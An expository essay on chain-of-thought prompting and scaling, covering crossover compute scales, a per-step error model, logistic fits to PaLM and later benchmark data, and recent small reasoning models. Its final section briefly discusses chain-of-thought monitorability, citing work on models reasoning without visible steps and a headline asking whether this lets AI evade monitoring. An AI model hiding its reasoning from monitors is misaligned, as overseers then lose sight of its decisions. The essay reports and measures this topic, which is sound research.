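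The crossover also depends on who writes the examples. With LaMDA 137B, reasoning examples by three writers gave GSM8K scores of 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6%, and a deliberately terse version gave 11.1%. All of them easily beat direct answering. At 68 billion parameters, chain of thought led direct answering by only 2.5 points, so a worse set of examples might have erased the lead. Wei and colleagues also mention that two of them could not write a working chain-of-thought prompt for reversing a list of five items, while a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly.

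### Other tasks and other methods

PaLM's results show how much the crossover varies by task. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when PaLM uses chain of thought instead of answering directly.

| Task | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (math, several steps) | +11.6 | +66.4 | +52.5 |
| Sports (is a sentence about an athlete plausible?) | +20.1 | +21.5 | +14.9 |
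| GSM8K (math, several steps) | −0.8 | +20.3 | +39.0 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions that combine facts) | −2.1 | +5.0 | +9.2 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | +2.4 | −3.2 | +10.6 |
| SingleOp (math, one step) | +4.8 | −2.3 | 0.0 |

On MultiArith, chain of thought already raises the smallest PaLM's score from 4.2% to 15.8%, so the crossover is below 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. On AQuA, the first clear gain comes at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the two smaller differences are noise because the test has only 254 questions. SingleOp problems take one operation, so they have no intermediate results to write down, and chain of thought adds little at any model size. Some tasks show no crossover in the range tested. On CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday life, the largest GPT-3's score fell from 79.5% to 73.5% with chain of thought.

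Chain of thought starts to help at the lowest compute on the last-letter puzzle. It raises LaMDA 2B's accuracy from 2.3% to over 6% and LaMDA 8B's from 1.5% to over 11%, so it helps below 7 × 10^21 FLOP. The paper says that the ability to do its symbolic tasks arises only at about 100 billion parameters. That is roughly true of doing them well, but the first gains appear in much smaller models.

The survey of emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues published the same year collects crossover scales for other methods. These are some of them.

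| Method | First model to benefit | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad for 8-digit addition | LaMDA, 40 million | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| Reference text for fact checking | Gopher, 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Chain of thought, math problems | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Majority vote over many chains of thought | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Chain of thought, StrategyQA | PaLM, 62 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
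| Chain of thought without solved examples | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Explanations added to the examples | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |

The highest figure is more than 5,000 times the lowest. Each figure is again an upper limit that depends on which models were tested.

A scratchpad is an earlier form of written reasoning in which researchers fine-tune a model to write out intermediate results before the final answer, such as the running sum and carry for each pair of digits in an addition problem. This helped a model with 40 million parameters, trained with about 1,400 times less compute than LaMDA needed to benefit from chain of thought on math problems. Unlike word problems, which each need a new plan, addition repeats one simple operation. The scratchpad model also learned the procedure from many fine-tuning examples, whereas a prompted model has to pick it up from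 eight. The result shows that small models can use written steps in at least some cases, but not how much of the difference comes from the task and how much from the training.

### What went wrong in small models

Wei and colleagues describe the small models' reasoning as fluent but illogical. They report that these models often failed to apply a demonstrated procedure to new names or symbols and were bad at arithmetic. Many of the models' outputs also became repetitive or digressed without reaching an answer that the scoring program could read.

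The published scores suggest that missing answers caused much of the drop in accuracy on some tasks. StrategyQA has yes/no questions, so random answers should score about 50%. The smallest LaMDA scored 46.4% when it answered directly and 24.9% with chain of thought. Bad reasoning that always ended in "yes" or "no" would be unlikely to score that low. A simpler explanation is that about half of the outputs contained no usable answer. On AQuA, which has five options, the same model fell from 23.5% to 8.3%, well below the 20% expected from guessing.

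To measure the effect of weak arithmetic, the team had a Python program redo every calculation in the model's reasoning. On MAWPS (the collection that includes MultiArith and SingleOp), the 20-billion-parameter model UL2 scored 16.6% when answering directly, 19.1% with chain of thought, and 42.7% when the program corrected its arithmetic. UL2 was often setting up the right calculation but getting the arithmetic wrong. On GSM8K, the program only raised its chain-of-thought score from 4.4% to 6.9%, so something other than arithmetic limited its accuracy on harder problems.

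The team read 50 wrong and 50 right answers that LaMDA 137B gave to GSM8K problems. Of the wrong answers, 8% needed only a correct calculation, 16% had a wrong number in an otherwise sound solution, and 22% lacked one step. The other 54% needed major changes, mostly because the model had misunderstood the problem. The reasoning was sound in all but one or two of the right answers, so the model rarely reached a right answer by luck.

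PaLM 62B made similar mistakes. Asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire, it multiplied 4 by 6 and got 24. PaLM 540B converted the length to 48 inches and got 8. Of 45 errors by the smaller model, 20 were misunderstandings like this one and 18 were missing steps. The larger model corrected a substantial share of both. These errors help to explain why the gain grows with scale, but because both models already benefit from chain of thought, the errors are weaker evidence about why an 8-billion-parameter model does worse with reasoning than without it.

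### Is it really the reasoning that helps?

With a chain-of-thought prompt, the model writes more before answering, gets examples that contain more information, and may write down a useful equation. The team tested these possible explanations separately with three other prompts for LaMDA 137B. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K and on two easier sets of math problems.

| Prompt | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv |
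|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6.5 | 29.5 | 40.1 |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 28.0 | 39.4 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 30.7 | 38.6 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 35.1 | 45.9 |
| Chain of thought, then answer | 14.3 | 36.7 | 46.6 |

The dots test whether extra computation alone is enough to improve accuracy. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it does more in total when its output is longer. The dots gave LaMDA extra tokens with no content, and accuracy did not improve. This is good evidence that extra tokens alone don't help an ordinary model, but weaker evidence against extra computation in general, because nobody had trained LaMDA to use dots, and there were only as many dots as characters in the equation, which is less text than a full chain of thought.

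Putting the reasoning after the answer tests whether the examples help only by making relevant knowledge easier for the model to use. The examples then contain the same explanations, but the model answers before it writes its own. The gain disappears, so the model has to write the steps first and use them to reach the answer. The difference is clearest on the last-letter puzzle, where accuracy is 77.5% with the reasoning first and 0% with the reasoning last.

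Prompting for an equation alone produces over three quarters of the gain from chain of thought on SVAMP and ASDiv, where most problems take a step or two, but none of the gain on GSM8K. The paper's explanation is that GSM8K problems are too hard to translate into one equation without working through them in words. Its own example doesn't fully fit that explanation. A player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote the equation 4 + 20 × 0.25, which confuses minutes with points but happens to equal 9, the right total. LaMDA then calculated the result as 6, so weak arithmetic may also account for part of the failure of equations.

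### How small errors add up over several steps

A simple model brings most of these results together. Suppose a problem takes n steps, the model gets each one right with probability r, and a single wrong step spoils the answer. If the steps are independent, accuracy with chain of thought is

r × r × ... × r = r^n

Let d be the accuracy of direct answering. Written reasoning wins when r^n > d, which means r > d^(1/n). For a problem with four steps:

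| Reliability of each step (r) | Accuracy of the whole chain (r^4) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 41% |
| 0.95 | 81% |

LaMDA 137B scored 6.5% on GSM8K by answering directly. Four steps with r = 0.5 would score slightly lower than that, and four steps with r = 0.8 would score over 34 points higher. The better a model does by answering directly, the higher r must be for chain of thought to help. At d = 50%, which a model can reach on yes/no questions by guessing, r has to exceed 0.84 over four steps. This may partly explain why chain of thought helped later on StrategyQA than on MultiArith.

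The chain's accuracy, r^n, rises slowly when r is low and steeply when r is high, because its slope with respect to r is n × r^(n−1). With n = 4, one extra percentage point of step reliability adds 0.03 points to the chain's accuracy at r = 0.2, 0.5 points at r = 0.5, and 3.4 points at r = 0.95. A small model can therefore get much better at individual steps while its score hardly changes.

To put this on a scaling curve, suppose that r itself follows a logistic curve with slope k, floor 0 and ceiling 1 as the logarithm of compute grows. Then r increases at a rate of k × r(1 − r) per order of magnitude, and the chain's accuracy increases at n × k × r^n × (1 − r). That rate is highest at r = n/(n + 1). For four steps, this is r = 0.8, where the slope is 0.33k, compared with a maximum of 0.25k for a single step. The midpoint of the chain's curve comes 1.7/k orders of magnitude later than that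 of a single step, and its transition width is 3.4/k instead of 4.4/k. So most of what the multiplication does is to delay the rise, and it makes the rise somewhat narrower as well. (Whether measured curves with chain of thought really are steeper is a matter for the next section.)

This is one way in which all-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look abrupt. Wei and colleagues considered such scoring an incomplete explanation of emergence, partly because it does not explain why the steps improve when they do. The same objection applies here, because the model derives the curve for accuracy from an assumed curve for r.

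Direct answering may not improve as fast because of the network's depth, a candidate explanation in the survey. Information passes through a network's layers in order, so a calculation with many sequential steps may need at least as many layers. A model that answers directly has to fit the whole calculation into one pass through its layers, but a model that writes down an intermediate result can read it back and start the next step from there. The SingleOp results suggest that writing down intermediate results doesn't help when a problem has only one step.

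However, the model fails a direct check. In the last-letter puzzle, each word in the name is roughly one step. PaLM 62B got about 85% of two-word names right, which implies a per-step reliability of r = 0.92 and predicts over 70% for four-word names, but it scored 13.4%. PaLM 540B got over 99% of two-word names right, which predicts at least 98% for four-word names, but it scored 63.0%. All the examples in the prompt had two words, so the longer names required a longer procedure than any example showed. Step reliability evidently varies within a single language model, falling when the problem departs from the examples.

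Other simplifications matter less, and some make the predicted accuracy too high while others make it too low. Some steps are harder than others, and a model that misreads the question will probably get several steps wrong. A model can also notice and correct a mistake, or guess the right option after a failed chain. If every failed chain still ended in a guess, chain of thought would never score below chance on a multiple-choice test. Small models did score below chance, so r has to cover finishing with a readable answer as well as reasoning correctly.

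### Where the threshold stands now

The rule about 100 billion parameters no longer holds. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a book-length treatment from 2026, still says chain of thought works only in sufficiently large models, but adds that the required size is shrinking as methods improve and developers fine-tune models to reason. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B has 494 million parameters and scores 41.8% on GSM8K with eight examples. PaLM 540B scored 17.9% on the same benchmark when answering directly and 56.9% with chain of thought.

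Qwen2.5-0.5B still fits a rule stated in training compute. Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens, so its training compute is 6 × 4.94 × 10^8 × 1.8 × 10^13, or about 5.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is within the 2022 range of 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP and more than PaLM 8B used, though Qwen2.5-0.5B has a sixteenth of the parameters. Developers in 2022 trained on far less text per parameter, so "100 billion parameters" and "10^23 FLOP" described the same models then, but they no longer do.

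Even the compute rule has exceptions. In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained three small models at Meta on 4.2 trillion tokens each. TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, released the even smaller Falcon-H1-Tiny models in 2026.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1-Tiny, instruction-tuned | 90 million | 0.8 trillion | 4.3 × 10^20 | 19–22% |
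| MobileLLM-R1, base | 140 million | 4.2 trillion | 3.5 × 10^21 | 16.3% |
| MobileLLM-R1, base | 360 million | 4.2 trillion | 9.1 × 10^21 | 39.4% |
| MobileLLM-R1, base | 950 million | 4.2 trillion | 2.4 × 10^22 | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5, base | 494 million | 18 trillion | 5.3 × 10^22 | 41.8% |
| Qwen3, base | 596 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 60.9% |

LaMDA 8B used 7 × 10^21 FLOP and scored 1.6% with chain of thought. The 360-million-parameter MobileLLM-R1 used only slightly more and scored 39.4%. Falcon-H1-Tiny scored more than twice as high as LaMDA 68B with about 300 times less training compute. Not all recent models do this well with so little compute. The Delphi model of van Adrichem and colleagues needed 10^23 FLOP to reach 25.9%, and SmolLM2-360M, an open model the same size as the MobileLLM-R1 above, scored 5.0%.

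The main difference is probably the training text. Mathematical collections supplied about 9% of MobileLLM-R1's text in the first half of training and about 36% in the second half. The 950-million-parameter model's error at predicting GSM8K text dropped sharply soon after the switch. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned their models and the SmolLM2 models on identical reasoning examples. At 360 million parameters, MobileLLM-R1 then scored 23.8% on GSM8K and SmolLM2 scored 7.4%, so the advantage must come from before the fine-tuning.

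TII tested the timing of reasoning text more directly. It trained one 90-million-parameter model on general text and then on reasoning examples, and another on reasoning examples from the beginning. The second model solved about 40% of the problems on a 500-question math test, compared with about 20% for the first. With up to 16 attempts per problem, the second solved 9 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME competition, and the first solved 2. In the step model, r is higher at the same compute because text full of worked solutions gives a language model more practice at individual steps and at finishing with an answer.

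These models seem to have needed less compute than they did, for two reasons. The first is that their developers relied on larger models. In the last 200 billion tokens of its training, MobileLLM-R1 was trained to match the predictions of Llama-3.1-8B. Running the larger model over that much text takes about 2 × 8 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^11 = 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP, nearly as much as the whole training of the 140-million-parameter model. Adding this moves the 360-million-parameter model just above 10^22 FLOP, while the 140-million-parameter model stays below. Training Llama-3.1-8B itself took far more compute, though developers can spread that over many uses.

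The other factor is training on benchmark data. About one billion of MobileLLM-R1's training tokens came from the training sets of common benchmarks, including GSM8K, whereas LaMDA had no comparable training. Part of the difference between 1.6% and 39.4% is therefore due to what is effectively task fine-tuning.

### Does written reasoning beat direct answers in these small models?

Finding the crossover requires each model's GSM8K score both with and without reasoning, and the table above lacks the scores without it. It is still fairly safe to infer that reasoning helps the 360-million-parameter model, because the best direct-answer score in the 2022 experiment, by Codex, was only 19.7%. The inference is less safe for the models that score 16% to 22%, since training on GSM8K-style questions could have improved their direct answers too.

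Pleias compared its *Baguettotron*, a model with 321 million parameters trained on 200 billion tokens (about 4 × 10^20 FLOP), with and without written reasoning. It found that turning the reasoning off made the model significantly worse on most tasks, but gave no figures. The comparison favours reasoning because the training data, described in Pleias' *SYNTH* (2025), never present a question with a bare answer, so the model has not practised answering directly. The biggest losses were in recalling encyclopedic facts, which needs few intermediate steps. The losses therefore seem to come more from the unfamiliar format than from missing steps in a calculation.

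Still, the data seem to matter a lot at this scale. Pleias reports that small models trained only on web text need trillions of tokens to score above chance on standard benchmarks, if they ever do. By contrast, Baguettotron showed a consistent signal on MMLU within two hours of training. Pleias' *Monad* (2025), with 56 million parameters and about 7 × 10^19 FLOP, also scores above chance on MMLU. Larger models helped write the training text here too, and the final training runs took under 1,000 of the project's 20,000 GPU-hours.

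Fine-tuned models provide some independent support. In *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, on worked solutions to math problems. They compared methods that keep all the intermediate steps inside the network with one that writes out the most informative fifth of the tokens. Writing those tokens raised average accuracy by a relative 9.6% at a similar length. This suggests that written intermediate results help even a very small model once it has learned to produce them, although the comparison was with silent reasoning, not direct answers.

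Chain of thought does not always help, even well above the old crossover. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) compared direct answers with chain of thought on 25 tasks. With chain of thought, average accuracy rose from 46% to 69% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 77% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but the models did worse on some tasks.

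Longer reasoning seems to start helping at a higher training compute than shorter reasoning does. Zhao and colleagues trained the three MobileLLM-R1 models further to follow instructions and write long chains of thought. On GSM8K, the 140-million-parameter model fell from 16.3% to 4.1% and the 360-million one from 39.4% to 24.5%, while the 950-million one rose from 61.6% to 67.5%. The base models had eight examples in the prompt and the final models had none, which could explain some of the losses. But LaMDA showed the same pattern in 2022, and here the losses turn into gains between 9 × 10^21 and 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The step model predicts this pattern when n grows and r does not.

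## Does chain of thought shift the curve or make it steeper?

On GSM8K, accuracy rises about twice as steeply with training compute when models write out their reasoning as when they answer directly. On some easier math problems, chain of thought shifts the curve slightly without changing its slope. The compute-equivalent gain from chain of thought therefore grows with scale on GSM8K but stays roughly constant on those easier problems.

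### How the gain sets the slope

Let x be the base-10 logarithm of training compute and f(x) the accuracy of direct answering. Suppose chain of thought is worth g(x) orders of magnitude to a model at x. That model then scores as well as a direct-answering model at x + g(x), so

accuracy with chain of thought = f(x + g(x))

and, by the chain rule,

slope with chain of thought = f′(x + g(x)) × (1 + g′(x))

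The first factor is the slope of the direct curve at the point where it reaches the same accuracy. The second is 1 + g′, where g′ is the number of orders of magnitude by which the gain grows when compute grows tenfold. So at any accuracy, the chain-of-thought curve is 1 + g′ times as steep as the direct curve.

A constant gain (g′ = 0) shifts the curve without changing its slope. If the gain grows by half an order of magnitude with each tenfold increase in compute, the curve becomes 1.5 times as steep. If the gain shrinks with scale, the curve becomes shallower, and if it shrinks by more than one order of magnitude with each tenfold increase, larger models do worse than smaller ones.

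The width follows from the same reasoning. Say the chain-of-thought curve completes 10% of its climb at x₁ and 90% at x₂. Direct answering reaches those two heights at x₁ + g(x₁) and x₂ + g(x₂), so

new width = old width − (g(x₂) − g(x₁))

The transition narrows by exactly the amount that the gain grows from one end of the new rise to the other. In the invented example with a width of 1.5 orders, a method worth 0.2 orders at the start of its rise and 0.7 at the end would cut the width to 1.0. (All this assumes that the method leaves the floor and ceiling where they were.)

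A crossover scale implies some steepening. If a method hurts small models and helps large ones, g goes from negative to positive, so g′ must be positive somewhere in between. But we can't infer from the crossover how much steeper the curve gets, or whether the steepening continues through the rest of the rise. We can't infer this from gains in percentage points either, for the same reason as with few-shot examples.

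### Fitting the PaLM scores

PaLM is a convenient test case because Google trained it at three sizes and Wei and colleagues tested each with and without chain of thought. The three models used about 3.7 × 10^22 (an estimate), 2.9 × 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute.

A logistic curve with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1 turns into a straight line if one plots the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of the accuracy p:

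ln(p/(1 − p)) = k(x − m)

The slope of the line is k and it crosses zero at the midpoint m. These are the GSM8K scores after the conversion:

| Model | x | Direct | Log-odds | Chain of thought | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 22.57 | 4.9% | −2.97 | 4.1% | −3.15 |
| PaLM 62B | 23.46 | 9.6% | −2.24 | 29.9% | −0.85 |
| PaLM 540B | 24.40 | 17.9% | −1.52 | 56.9% | +0.28 |

The least-squares slope is the sum of (x − average x) × log-odds, divided by the sum of (x − average x)². The average x is 23.48, the three deviations from it are −0.91, −0.01 and 0.92, and their squares add up to 1.67.

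For direct answering, the first sum is 1.32, so k = 1.32/1.67 = 0.79. The width is 4.39/0.79, or about 5.6 orders of magnitude. The average log-odds is −2.24, so the line reaches zero 2.24/0.79 = 2.8 orders of magnitude above the average x, and the midpoint is near 10^26.3 FLOP.

For chain of thought, the first sum is 3.13, so k = 1.87 and the width is 2.4 orders of magnitude. The average log-odds is −1.24, so the midpoint is 0.66 orders of magnitude above the average x, near 10^24.1 FLOP.

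The same calculation works for other tasks where the model has to write the answer itself, such as date understanding, where the model has to work out, for example, what the date was ten days ago.

| Task | Width, direct | Width, chain of thought | Midpoint, direct | Midpoint, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.6 | 2.4 | 10^26.3 | 10^24.1 |
| Date understanding | 4.3 | 3.2 | 10^24.4 | 10^23.8 |
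| ASDiv | 3.8 | 3.8 | 10^23.4 | 10^23.4 |
| SVAMP | 3.2 | 2.7 | 10^23.7 | 10^23.6 |
| MultiArith | 2.8 | 1.8 | 10^24.8 | 10^23.2 |

On GSM8K, chain of thought multiplies the slope by 2.4, so the gain grows by about 1.4 orders of magnitude for each order of magnitude of compute. On ASDiv, it shifts the curve almost in parallel, by less than 0.1 orders of magnitude. The result on SVAMP is only slightly different. The problems in those two sets are short, so written reasoning can add little.

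MultiArith seems to show a large shift and a moderate steepening together, and its midpoint moves by 1.6 orders.

### How far to trust three points

Few of these estimates are precise to the decimal place. On GSM8K, the midpoint for direct prompting is at almost two orders of magnitude more training compute than the largest PaLM, which scored 17.9%. There are no data from this model family for the upper four fifths of that curve, so that part is extrapolated using the logistic formula.

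The main result can be checked without extrapolation. With chain of thought, PaLM's score rises from 4.1% to 29.9% between the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter models, which are 0.89 orders of magnitude apart. With direct answering, it rises from 4.9% to only 17.9% between the 8-billion and 540-billion models, which are 1.83 orders apart. Chain of thought therefore covers more than the full range observed with direct answering in less than half the distance, so 1 + g′ averages at least 1.83/0.89, or about 2, over that stretch.

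Sampling noise is also too small to change the conclusion. With 1,319 questions, each fitted slope has a standard error of about 0.08, and the two slopes differ by 1.08.

The assumed ceiling is a bigger concern, at least for the midpoint. Suppose that direct answering can never exceed 50% on GSM8K, perhaps because some problems need more sequential steps than the network's layers allow. The three direct scores fit a 50% ceiling about as well as a 100% ceiling. Lowering the ceiling to 50% reduces the width only from 5.6 to 4.9 orders of magnitude, but it lowers the midpoint from 10^26.3 to 10^25.1.

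The log-odds of the chain-of-thought scores also don't lie on a straight line. They rise by 2.6 per order of magnitude between the first two models and by 1.2 between the last two. Those slopes would give widths of 1.7 and 3.6 orders, and the fitted width of 2.4 falls between them.

A ceiling of 61% would remove the bend completely and reduce the width to 1.5. Such a ceiling could conceivably be a limit of PaLM with this prompt, but not of the benchmark, since Codex scored 63.1% with the same prompt and later models have passed 95%. Even without a ceiling, the slower stretch is steeper than any part of the direct curve, where the log-odds rise by about 0.8 per order of magnitude throughout.

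The fits assume a floor of zero, but small models that answer directly get a few GSM8K problems right by producing a plausible small number. The three smallest LaMDA models scored between 2.6% and 3.6% that way. With a floor of 3%, the width of the direct-answering curve shrinks from 5.6 to 3.6 orders of magnitude. A floor near zero is realistic for chain of thought, because the smallest LaMDA model scored 0.4% with it. The chain-of-thought curve is then still steeper, but by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 2.4.

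On MultiArith the floor matters much more. Small LaMDA models scored 5% to 6% by answering directly, and PaLM's direct scores are 4.2%, 7.3% and 42.2%. If the floor is 5%, the 62-billion-parameter model is barely above it, and nearly all of the visible rise happens between the last two models. A curve through those two is about 1.3 orders of magnitude wide, which is narrower than the 1.8 for chain of thought. The apparent steepening on MultiArith may therefore come entirely from a wrong floor, and the data are compatible with a shift of more than an order of magnitude with no steepening. Of these five tasks, only GSM8K provides strong evidence that chain of thought narrows the transition.

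The last-letter puzzle shows how comparing fitted curves can fail. Across three sizes of PaLM, direct accuracy on two-word names was 2.6%, 6.8% and 7.6%, while accuracy with chain of thought rose from under 20% to over 99%. A logistic fit with a ceiling of 100% gives direct answering a width of about 7 orders of magnitude and a midpoint near 10^28 FLOP. A simpler reading is that direct answering levels off below 10% and has no midpoint in the relevant sense. If so, chain of thought raised the ceiling, and it would be a mistake to ask how much steeper it made the curve.

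### Fits to dozens of models

Ruan and colleagues had far more data. They fitted separate logistic curves for direct answers and for chain of thought, using 47 base models with no more training compute than Llama-2 7B. They held back 30 stronger ones to test the predictions. The tasks came from GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, with scores corrected for guessing.

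Their horizontal axis is Llama-2-equivalent compute. The published formula for direct answers on GSM8K is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 1.09 × log10(C) − 4.77

and for chain of thought it is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 2.04 × log10(C) − 5.53

If C is in units of 10^21 FLOP, as in the paper's list of models, the formulas imply these widths and midpoints:

| Task and method | Slope k | Width | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
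| GSM8K, direct | 1.09 | 4.0 | 10^25.4 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 2.04 | 2.2 | 10^23.7 |
| GSM8K, vote over five chains | 2.19 | 2.0 | 10^23.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, direct | 1.26 | 3.5 | 10^24.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, chain of thought | 1.62 | 2.7 | 10^24.1 |

The GSM8K results agree fairly well with PaLM's. With chain of thought, the curve's width is 2.2 orders of magnitude in the GSM8K results and 2.4 in PaLM's, and the slope grows by factors of 1.9 and 2.4 respectively. The widths for direct answering agree less closely (4.0 and 5.6), as expected, since both of those curves are mostly extrapolation.

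On BIG-Bench Hard the slope grows by a factor of only 1.3, perhaps partly because the score is an average over many different tasks. If each task has its own midpoint, the average rises slowly even when every curve is steep, so the spread of midpoints would partly hide any steepening of the individual curves.

These slopes are less well supported than you might expect from the number of models. Dozens of models determine how scores on other benchmarks translate into GSM8K accuracy, but to express the result in FLOP, Ruan and colleagues fit a line through the Llama-2 family, which has three members spanning exactly one order of magnitude. The slope per order of magnitude of compute therefore again depends on three models, and an oddity in one of them, such as a 7-billion-parameter model that happened to be bad at code, would affect both slopes, though not necessarily equally.

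The held-out tests are more reassuring. On GSM8K, curves fitted to weaker models predicted the performance of stronger ones fairly accurately under each method, whereas predictions from raw training compute were less reliable. The team also published its formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models. The forecasts for chain of thought were reasonable, while those for direct answers followed the general trend but were, in the paper's words, "a bit off". The direct-answer curve is therefore less certain in both datasets, and every estimate of the gain from chain of thought depends on it.

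Ruan and colleagues also looked at which benchmark scores are associated with success under each method. For GSM8K, the weight on MMLU rises from 1.53 with direct answers to 5.03 with chain of thought, and the weight on HumanEval, a programming test, rises from 1.92 to 2.58. The weight on HellaSwag falls from 1.22 to about zero. They conclude that scaling a model in ways that improve knowledge and code widens the gap between the methods.

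I would keep only the half about code. On BIG-Bench Hard the HumanEval weight also rises with chain of thought, from 3.63 to 5.62, but the MMLU weight falls from 1.41 to 0.84. The benchmarks are so strongly correlated that a regression can easily shift weight from one to another. Still, if training on code does raise the gain, then g depends on a model's training data as well as its compute, and chain of thought could steepen the curves of two model families by different amounts on the same test.

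### Why voting adds so little slope

In majority voting, also called self-consistency, the tester samples several chains of thought for each question and takes the most common final answer. Ruan and colleagues sampled five, which raised the slope by 7%, from 2.04 to 2.19, whereas chain of thought itself had raised it by 87%.

According to the fits, using chain of thought instead of direct answering is equivalent to increasing training compute by 1.0 orders of magnitude at the compute of Llama-2 7B and by 1.9 at that of Llama-2 70B. Adding voting to chain of thought contributes another 0.04 orders at the smaller size and 0.11 at the larger, so its gain also grows with scale but stays small.

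At the compute of Llama-2 70B, the fitted accuracy is 61% for a single chain and 66% for the five-chain vote. The vote would be right 92% of the time if each chain had an independent 61% chance of being right on every question and no two wrong chains ever gave the same answer, because the right answer would then win whenever at least two of the five chains gave it.

The most likely reason for the shortfall is that accuracy varies from question to question. A model that averages 61% gets many questions right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, and voting doesn't change the result on either kind. Voting can help only on the questions in between, and only if the wrong chains reach different answers.

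The comparison also puts voting at a slight disadvantage. The single chain of thought comes from greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable next token. The five voting chains are generated with some randomness, which tends to make each one a bit less accurate, so voting has to make up for that loss before it shows any gain. Using more than five chains would presumably help too, but the fits don't cover that.

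### When direct answering catches up

A benchmark has a maximum score, so the two curves must meet again at that score unless direct answering levels off early. The table extends Ruan and colleagues' two GSM8K formulas to higher compute. From 10^25 FLOP on, it illustrates the shapes of the curves and is not a forecast.

| Llama-2-equivalent compute (FLOP) | Direct | Chain of thought | Gap in points | Gain in orders of magnitude |
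|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2% | 3% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 10^23 | 7% | 19% | 12 | 1.0 |
| 10^24 | 18% | 64% | 46 | 1.9 |
| 10^25 | 40% | 93% | 53 | 2.8 |
| 10^26 | 66% | 99% | 33 | 3.7 |
| 10^27 | 85% | 100% | 14 | 4.5 |

The gap in points between chain of thought and direct answering peaks around 10^25 FLOP and then closes, while the gain in compute keeps growing. Both columns describe the same pair of curves. So a report that chain of thought "no longer helps" on a benchmark may just mean that direct answering has become good enough there.

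The PaLM scores on MultiArith show the start of this. Chain of thought adds 66 points at 62 billion parameters but only 53 at 540 billion, because by then direct answering has begun to improve. In the logistic fits (with a floor of zero), the gain instead grows slightly, from about 2.0 to 2.2 orders of magnitude.

On easier problems the gap was already gone in 2022. AddSub is a set of addition and subtraction problems that need only a step or two:

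| Model | AddSub, direct | AddSub, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 29.4% | 31.4% |
| PaLM 62B | 74.7% | 78.2% |
| PaLM 540B | 93.9% | 91.9% |
| GPT-3 175B | 83.3% | 81.3% |
| Codex | 90.9% | 89.1% |

On AddSub, the three strongest models all score about two points lower with chain of thought. The benchmark has only a few hundred questions, so no single drop means much, but chain of thought clearly gives these models no gain.

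From results like these, Wei and colleagues suggested that chain of thought helps most when the task is hard and takes several steps, the model is large, and the direct scaling curve is relatively flat. The last condition is partly arithmetic if the gain is measured in compute, because the flatter the direct curve, the more extra compute it takes to match a given improvement. An improvement of one unit in log-odds is equivalent to 1/k orders of magnitude of compute, where k is the slope of the direct curve. With PaLM's direct slopes, this is 1.3 orders on GSM8K and 0.7 on SVAMP.

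The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that Mehrafarin and Konstas tested still scored over 20 points higher on average with written reasoning than when answering directly.

### What current models can do without writing

Frontier models have become much better at solving problems in a single pass, so the lower curve has moved up a long way. The UK AI Security Institute measured this for a technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. Its researchers had models answer math problems without written working, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it.

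OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article by 凤凰网科技 on the Chinese news site Ifeng. No model tested earlier had got beyond about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, not of how long the model took.

Most GSM8K problems would take a competition student well under 6 minutes. A model at this level should therefore get most of them right without writing out any reasoning, so chain of thought could add only a few points. This is an inference from the difficulty ratings, but it is very likely right.

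The jump from 6 to 40 minutes concerns direct answering alone, so it doesn't show that written reasoning is now worth less compute. The compute gain from reasoning would shrink only if direct answering improved faster with compute than chain of thought does at the same level of accuracy. Testing that would require matched scores, with and without reasoning, on problems hard enough that neither method is near the ceiling, as well as the models' training compute, to put the scores on a scaling curve.

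Direct answering may have improved so much because base models have become better at predicting text. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A forum post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the same correlation. More training compute normally lowers perplexity, so this correlation is roughly what a rising direct curve would look like if it were plotted against perplexity instead of FLOP.

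Compute is one cause, but Wang and colleagues found that some changes in architecture also improve reasoning without a chain of thought. One candidate is looping, where the network passes its intermediate results through the same layers several times before producing a token. draganover cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra works this way.

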